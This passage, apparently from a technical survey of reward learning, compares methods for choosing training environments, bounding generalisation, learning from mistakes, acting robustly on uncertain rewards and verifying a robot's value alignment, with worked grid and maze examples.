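| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The 2024 regret rule | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking the environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the arbitrarily diverse sets, active selection reduced the worst loss by about a third compared with choosing the dynamics in turn. It focused on the most unusual dynamics and on those that had the most in common with the rest. In the uniformly diverse sets, it chose all the dynamics about equally often and had little advantage.

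The set of environments available to the learner affected its loss more than its method of choosing among them. Even the learner that took the environments in turn had a much lower loss with a uniformly diverse set than the best active learner had with an arbitrarily diverse one. It is unclear why the uniformly diverse sets worked so well. The researchers aimed for a second principal angle of 45° between the environments' dynamics, but the average they report is only about 2°, compared with 33° in the other sets.

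In this test, learning a reward worked better than copying the expert only when the learner had seen several environments. A reward learned in just one environment did worse than copying the expert there, even though learning a reward is supposed to work better when the dynamics change.

The warm-up made the results slightly worse. In another test on arbitrarily diverse sets, a warm-up lasting a third of the rounds increased the worst loss in the available environments by about 15%. Taking turns for the whole test roughly tripled that loss.

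Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, without looking at any demonstrations. This would be useful when an expert is available only once. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the best version had a loss of 12.6 on the unseen dynamics, the same as active selection. But in a set of mazes, choosing in advance did worse than taking turns.

These mazes each had 49 cells, including three goals with random rewards. With 100 mazes to choose from, active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach a worst-case loss that taking turns reached with 100. With a warm-up, active selection caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The loss was measured on the 100 available mazes, so this result shows that the learner needed fewer demonstrations, not that its reward worked in new mazes.

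### Can an unsolvable maze be informative?

About a third of these mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off every goal. The active learner often chose these unsolvable mazes. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who argue against random mazes partly because some are unsolvable and "yield no information at all".

The answer depends on how the expert behaves when no reward is available. Suppose walls confine the expert to an area where every cell has zero reward. All policies are equally good there, so a perfect expert might do anything, such as stay in one corner. The learner couldn't tell whether the corner has a small reward or the expert chose it arbitrarily.

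An entropy-regularised expert would move at random in an area where no cell is better than the rest. With an η of 20, it would choose an action 7.4 times as often as one that was worse by only 0.1. A hundred steps of random movement are therefore good evidence that no cell in the area is better than the rest, so the learner can rule out all of these cells as goals after one demonstration.

ED-BIRL also assumes a noisy expert, so it could learn something from random movement. An unsolvable maze yields no information if the expert cannot move at all, as in one of the environments that Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately included, but it may yield some if the expert has room to walk around.

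Real people may not behave like either kind of expert. Someone who can't see a way to the goal might stand still and wait for help. A learner that assumes random movement would then infer that the person likes that spot. Unsolvable mazes are therefore risky to use with people, though they are a good choice for simulated experts.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where random behaviour is uninformative. One cell in its grid is a "jail" that the agent can never leave. Every action there has the same effect, so a noisy expert picks one at random. An earlier method chose to start demonstrations where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. It therefore started every demonstration in the jail and gained no information about the reward.

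In the jail, the expert acts at random whatever the reward is. In a closed-off area with room to move, the expert does so only if all the cells are equally good. A selection rule has to distinguish between these two cases, and expected information gain does:

EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(τ | R, ξ) − log p(τ | ξ) ]

Here ξ is the setup of the environment and τ is a demonstration. The first term is the log probability of the demonstration for an expert with reward R, and the second is the log of its average probability over all the rewards the learner considers possible. In the jail the two terms are always equal, so the expected gain is zero.

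Bajgar and colleagues' formula can be used to choose dynamics, but in their experiments the learner chose only the starting cell. It was less uncertain about the reward and had a better policy than learners that started at random or used simpler rules. A complete demonstration was more useful than the expert's action in a single cell, but less useful than the expert's actions in as many separate cells as a demonstration contains (8.8 on average). The better option therefore depends on which takes the expert less time.

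Nitschke and colleagues (2024) apply an entropy rule to environments, choosing those that maximise the entropy of the behaviour.

### Showing a designer where the reward fails

Some people can write down a reward but get parts of it wrong. An engineer designing a self-driving car might choose reward weights that work in a few traffic situations, later discover another where the car misbehaves, and adjust the weights. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) speeds this up by having the robot look for situations where the reward may fail.

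The robot treats the designer's weights w̃ as a proxy for the true weights w*, and trusts them only in the environments where the designer has tested them:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β · Σ R*(ξᵢ) )

where ξᵢ is the trajectory that the proxy produces in the i-th environment and R* is its return under the true weights. A designer is therefore likely to choose any weights that lead to good behaviour in the tested environments, whether or not they are correct.

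For example, a designer who has tested a robot only in environment A might write weights of −1 for road, −2.6 for mud and −10 for water. These work perfectly in A, but so would a weight of −3 for mud, and the robot accounts for this. It could then propose environment C, where the designer would see it walk through the mud and could increase the penalty.

To choose the next environment, the robot estimates how much the designer's revision would reduce its uncertainty about w*. It looks only one revision ahead and, to save computation, assumes that the designer will write the true weights next time. The designer can either find new weights that work in all the environments so far or, more easily, write separate weights for the new environment.

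He and Dragan tested this with robotics experts and simulated designers, using a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The reward was based on six features. The car's behaviour in held-out environments improved faster when the robot proposed environments, which tended to be edge cases where the current reward failed.

The designer must notice when the car does something wrong and know which weights to change, but doesn't have to demonstrate anything. The robot can propose only situations from the environments available during development. He and Dragan warn that if the car later meets very different situations, it may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

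## What carries over to unseen environments

A teacher can only use the environments available during training, but the robot may later work in many others. Whether a taught reward still works there depends on how the new environments relate to the old ones and on what happens when the reward is wrong.

### Environments from the same distribution

Larian and colleagues assume that the training environments and the new ones are drawn independently at random from the same distribution, so they expect a reward that works in training to work in new environments too. This assumption makes it possible to bound the regret in new environments, but they do not prove such a bound.

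A reward fails in an environment if it causes more regret there than the teacher tolerates. If it fails in a fraction p of the environments in the distribution, the chance that it works in all of N randomly drawn environments is (1 − p)ᴺ. With 40 environments, this chance is below 5% if p is above 7.2%. So if a reward is fixed before testing and works in all 40, we can be fairly confident that it fails in at most 7.2% of new environments from the same distribution.

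A learner does not fix its reward in advance, though. It picks one that fits the training environments, and with many candidates, a bad reward may fit by luck. If there are K candidates, the chance that any reward with a failure rate above p works in all the training environments is at most

K · (1 − p)ᴺ

Four weights with 32 possible values each give about a million candidate reward functions. Training on 40 environments then guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the learned reward fails in at most 34% of new environments. Reducing this to 5% would take about 330 training environments. The bound is pessimistic because many of the million candidates lead to the same behaviour. Bounding average regret from this result also requires a limit on the regret from a single failure.

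HSCOT gives feedback in only a few environments, and these are not a random sample because the teacher chose them. The generalisation argument still holds for demonstrations, since full coverage makes the learned reward work in all 40 training environments, including those the teacher skipped.

Held-out environments are a more direct check, because the learner never fitted its reward to them. If a reward works in all 10 held-out environments tested, its failure rate is at most 26% with 95% confidence. Larian and colleagues' GridWorld results cover 100 held-out grids for each type of feedback, ten from each repetition, so they are better evidence about the method than about any single reward it produced.

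### A feature that never varied

None of this helps if the new environments come from a different distribution. Suppose a robot crosses road, mud and bridge cells, with true weights of −1, −3 and −4. In every training environment, a river separates the start from the goal, and every route crosses exactly one bridge cell. The teacher might compare a route with 5 road cells and 1 bridge cell to one with 2 mud cells and 1 bridge cell. Both routes include the bridge, so its weight cancels out of the comparison, however many of these environments the teacher uses.

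In a new environment, the robot must choose between 8 cells of road and a shortcut with 3 cells of road and 2 of bridge:

| Weights for road, mud, bridge | Return of the road | Return of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −4 (true) | −8 | −11 | Road |
| −1, −3, 0 | −8 | −3 | Shortcut, regret 3 |

A max-margin learner would give the bridge a weight of exactly zero, because the overall size of its weights is limited and a nonzero weight for the bridge would use up part of that limit without widening any margin.

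The problem is visible in the feature differences between routes. Every difference in training had a zero for the bridge, but in the new environment the difference is (5, 0, −2). A list of the features present in training would not show this, because every training environment contained a bridge. This is structural ambiguity again, and it accounts for the extra term in the second theorem of Villin and colleagues.

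A robot that knows the new dynamics could check for untested directions before acting and ask a person for help if it finds one. This check would not catch mistakes caused by loose inequalities, such as the one in environment C.

### Learning from mistakes in new tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) does not assume that new tasks resemble old ones. Tasks can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and the person demonstrates only when the robot makes a serious mistake.

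The reward in each task has two parts. One is the known goal of the task, such as parking a car. The other, θ*, is what the person cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The robot does not know θ* and has to learn it. Each round goes as follows:

1. A task arrives. The robot knows its dynamics, starting states and goal.
2. The robot proposes a policy, using its current estimate of θ*.
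3. The person judges the policy. If it loses at most ε compared with the best policy, the round ends.
4. If it loses more, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour.

The robot keeps an ellipsoid that contains every θ it still considers possible, and uses the centre as its estimate. With a single unknown weight, the ellipsoid is just an interval. Suppose a cell of road costs 1 and the robot knows only that a cell of mud costs between 1 and 5. The true cost is 1.5, and the person tolerates a loss of up to 2:

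| Task | Estimated cost of mud | Robot's choice | Loss | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 road or 20 mud | 3 | Road | 10 (mistake) | 1 to 3 |
| 10 road or 6 mud | 2 | Road | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 40 road or 22 mud | 2 | Road | 7 (mistake) | 1 to 2 |
| 30 road or 18 mud | 1.5 | Mud | 0 | 1 to 2 |

The first demonstration shows that the penalty for mud is at most 2. The algorithm uses only the weaker bound of 3, the old estimate, which is enough for the proof.

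Amin and colleagues prove that with d unknown values, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

When the robot makes a mistake, the person's behaviour is better than the robot's by more than ε under the true reward, but the robot's behaviour is at least as good under the robot's estimate. The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid, and the robot can discard the other half of the ellipsoid.

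The robot then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. This adds back some of what it discarded, but the new ellipsoid's volume is still at most e^(−1/(2(d + 1))) times the old one's. With four unknown values (d = 4), each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 9.5%.

The robot never discards a reward that differs from the true one by less than ε/2 in every value. The volume of the remaining rewards therefore can't fall below that of this small region, so the mistakes must eventually stop.

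The bound grows quickly with the number of unknowns, d. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the person tolerates an average loss of 0.1 per step. An environment with 5 states has four unknown values, since one state serves as the zero point. The robot then makes at most 175 mistakes. With 101 states, the limit is about 121,000 mistakes. If the reward is linear in known features, d is the number of features, however many states there are.

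Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε). The adversary asks about one value at a time and sets the task's goal so that the robot has an even chance of getting it wrong. A robot that can choose its own tasks can test all the states at once, so it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations.

In practice, a person might watch the robot act instead of judging its whole policy. Amin and colleagues adapt the method by having the person check each action and demonstrate from the state where the robot went wrong, since a demonstration from the usual starting state might never reach that state. The robot also waits for a batch of mistakes before updating, because a single demonstration can be unrepresentative when outcomes are random.

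The bound limits how many mistakes the robot makes, but not how bad each one is or when it happens. The robot could complete a thousand tasks successfully and still make a mistake on the first one where bridges matter. The person therefore has to keep supervising, and the method suits jobs where someone can catch a mistake before it does much harm.

### Acting on an uncertain reward

Until it gets more feedback, the robot has to act on a feasible region that may contain very different rewards. Most methods pick one reward that fits and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose making the choice with the smallest loss in the worst case:

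min over x of max over r in 𝓡 of L(r, x)

Here x is what the learner chooses (such as a policy), 𝓡 is the feasible region, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward.

For example, suppose a robot knows that road costs 1 per cell and mud costs between 1 and 5. It can take 10 cells of road, 4 cells of mud, or a mixed route with 5 cells of road and 2 of mud:

| Route | Regret if mud costs 1 | Regret if mud costs 5 | Average cost |
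|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Mud | 0 | 10 | 12 |

A robot that arbitrarily picks a cost of mud near 1 takes the mud and risks a regret of 10. A robot that minimises the average cost, treating every cost of mud from 1 to 5 as equally likely, takes the road. A robot that follows the worst-case rule takes the mixed route, whose regret is never above 5.

No single penalty for mud makes the mixed route better than both of the others, so a robot that settles on one penalty before planning would have no reason to choose the mixed route. Lazzati and Metelli similarly note that when the learner has to output a reward, the most robust one may lie outside the feasible region.

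In a numerical example, a simulated person, Alice, likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. After six pieces of feedback, the learner must estimate how much more she values a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The rewards that fit the feedback put this difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The worst-case rule chooses the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true value is 0.39, so the midpoint is wrong by 0.19.

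The worst-case error is useful in itself because it shows when the feedback is insufficient. Here the possible answers include both positive and negative values, so the learner can't be sure which policy Alice prefers. The Rob-ReL algorithm can combine demonstrations and comparisons from several environments, but it is mainly for estimating preferences between two given policies. Computing a robust policy for a new environment is generally harder.

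Planning for the worst case can also make a robot too cautious. Feedback from environment A alone sets no upper limit on the penalty for mud, so every route through mud has unlimited worst-case regret, and the robot would never cross mud if it could take a road. This approach works only if something else limits the possible rewards, and that limit then affects which route the robot chooses.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the same two researchers, Lazzati and Metelli, minimise the average regret instead. This means planning with the average reward in the feasible region, which they call the centroid. The result depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data, so they choose a set of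 rewards that makes every policy they consider equally likely.

For a perfect expert, the centroid reward in each state the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is log π(a|s), apart from scaling. This is the reward in Cao and colleagues' formula with v(s) set to zero everywhere, because positive and negative values of v are equally common in the set and cancel out. The learner can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics.

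This convenience causes errors when the dynamics change. In the earlier example with two buttons, the centroid assigns the left button its whole advantage of 11, including the 9 that comes from the room behind it. After an engineer swaps the buttons, the robot still presses left, although this is now worse than pressing right by 7.

Lazzati and Metelli show similar behaviour in a 10-by-10 grid. When they reversed the directions of the arrow actions, the robot tried to repeat the expert's actions even though these now moved it the opposite way. When the reward can take any value for each state and action, averaging over the ambiguity comes close to copying the expert. A short list of features, or demonstrations from a second environment, would give the learner more information.

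### Testing a learned reward

People can also test a robot before it starts work. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (*Value Alignment Verification*, 2020) compare this to a driving test that uses a few questions and works for any robot. They call a policy ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every state, it loses at most ε in value under the human's reward compared with the optimal policy. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

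The simplest test asks for the robot's reward weights and checks them against the half-spaces from the human's optimal policy. In the six-cell grid of Brown and Niekum, the robot passes if w₀ < 0 and 2.539 · w₀ > w₁:

| Robot's weights for white and grey | w₀ < 0 | 2.539 · w₀ > w₁ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| −1, −2 | Yes | No | Fail |
| 0, −1 | No | Yes | Fail |

The strict inequalities exclude weights on the edge of the behavioural equivalence class, such as 0 and −1.

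If a robot cannot report its weights, the tester can ask for the rewards of at most k states, where k is the number of features, and work out the weights from those. The tester can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. In a grid where the robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two such questions were enough: whether it preferred going to the goal over continuing to walk, and whether it preferred walking on land over walking in water.

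Brown and colleagues prove that a robot that passes the test will act optimally under the human's reward in that environment, assuming that the robot maximises a reward and that this reward is linear in the same features as the human's. A robot that fails may still be aligned. For example, the human may think that left and straight on are equally good and that right is worse. A robot that ranks left first, right second and straight on last always does something the human likes, but it fails the test.

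Watching what a robot does cannot give an exact guarantee, because a robot that acts at random could pass any finite test by chance. If one action out of four is correct in each state, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing a test with one question in each of five states. More questions lower this chance but never make it zero. If the robot is known to maximise a reward, its actions are more informative, and tests built from SCOT's demonstrations were almost perfectly accurate in simulated grids.

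A robot that passes a test in one environment may still behave badly in another. The robot with weights of −1 for white cells and −3 for grey cells passes the test for the six-cell grid, where the true weights are −1 and −4. If it has to choose between 7 white cells and 2 grey ones, it takes the grey ones, for a regret of 1 without discounting. When the tester knows all the environments where the robot will work, Brown and colleagues suggest combining their constraints into one test.

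They also prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two environments to check whether a robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. The tester must see the robot's complete optimal policy in both. Amin and Singh's learner needed more environments because it had to search for the rewards, whereas the tester already knows them.

Two environments can be enough to test a robot that chooses between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. In the earlier example, state 3 was at 0.3 on the scale from worst to best, and state 4 was at 0.7. The tester can set the probability of reaching the best state to 0.31 from state 3 and 0.71 from state 4 in one environment, and to 0.29 and 0.69 in the other. An aligned robot gambles in the first environment and stays put in the second. A robot that does this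 must place both states within 0.01 of their true positions.

Brown and colleagues bound the regret that such small errors can cause. If the two reward functions differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, the robot's regret is at most ε in any environment with discount factor γ. The rewards in the example span 10 units, so an error of 0.01 on the scale is 0.1 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, the regret is at most 2, compared with a highest possible return of 120.

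People who cannot write down their reward can still create a test from their preferences. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six of the 100 preferences collected. A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot study was much less accurate, at 72%.

### Evidence of failure in new settings

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested how well imitation methods cope with changes to a task's setup. A simulated robot with a gripper had to do eight tasks, such as pushing a block into a corner or sorting blocks by colour. All the demonstrations for a task started from one fixed arrangement. The tests changed one thing at a time, such as the positions, colours, shapes or number of blocks, or the friction.

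The methods that Toyer and colleagues tested depended heavily on the original arrangement, and did especially badly after large changes in position or colour. Training on several tasks, adding random variation to the images and changing the camera view sometimes helped with small changes but not with large ones. A person could work out the goal from the arrangements the researchers chose, because people already know, for example, that colour is unlikely to matter when there is only one block. The study's main methods learn policies, so the results are better evidence about imitation than about inferred rewards.

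Hand-written rewards can also overfit to the conditions in which people tuned them. Larian and colleagues cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023) on this problem. Newer results on inferred rewards are consistent with this. For example, rewards inferred from a single environment had high losses in the 2026 experiments by Villin and colleagues.

The experiments on choosing environments used grids, mazes and simulated control. They do not show how well the same methods would work for the reward models used to train language models, which score written answers. A prompt is like an environment in that it determines which answers a person can compare, but the relevant features of an answer are much harder to list than features such as road and mud. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network could supply the features, with a linear layer on top.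 The constraints would then apply to that last layer, but they could not reveal a feature the network had failed to learn.

### Guiding human teachers

In the study by Sun and colleagues, 20 novices taught a robot arm by scoring its movements. Each participant used a slider to score eight movements, first for reaching a point and then for reaching a line. Everyone then practised scoring movements towards the point, but only half saw the ideal score next to their own. Afterwards, all participants repeated both tests.

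The guided group's scoring errors fell by 83% on the skill they had practised, and the robot's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.013). Their scoring errors fell by 64% on reaching a line, which they had not practised. The robot's performance on this skill improved by 70%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the robot learned better. Sun and colleagues suggest that the measure was insensitive because several policies earn the same reward when the target is a line. The unguided group did not improve significantly on either skill.

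The study shows that people can learn to give more accurate scores and apply what they learned to a similar skill. The software picked the movements at random, so the participants never had to decide which examples would be informative, and the robot stayed in the same workspace. Neither this study nor the earlier ones by Cakmak and colleagues tested whether guidance would help people choose good training environments.
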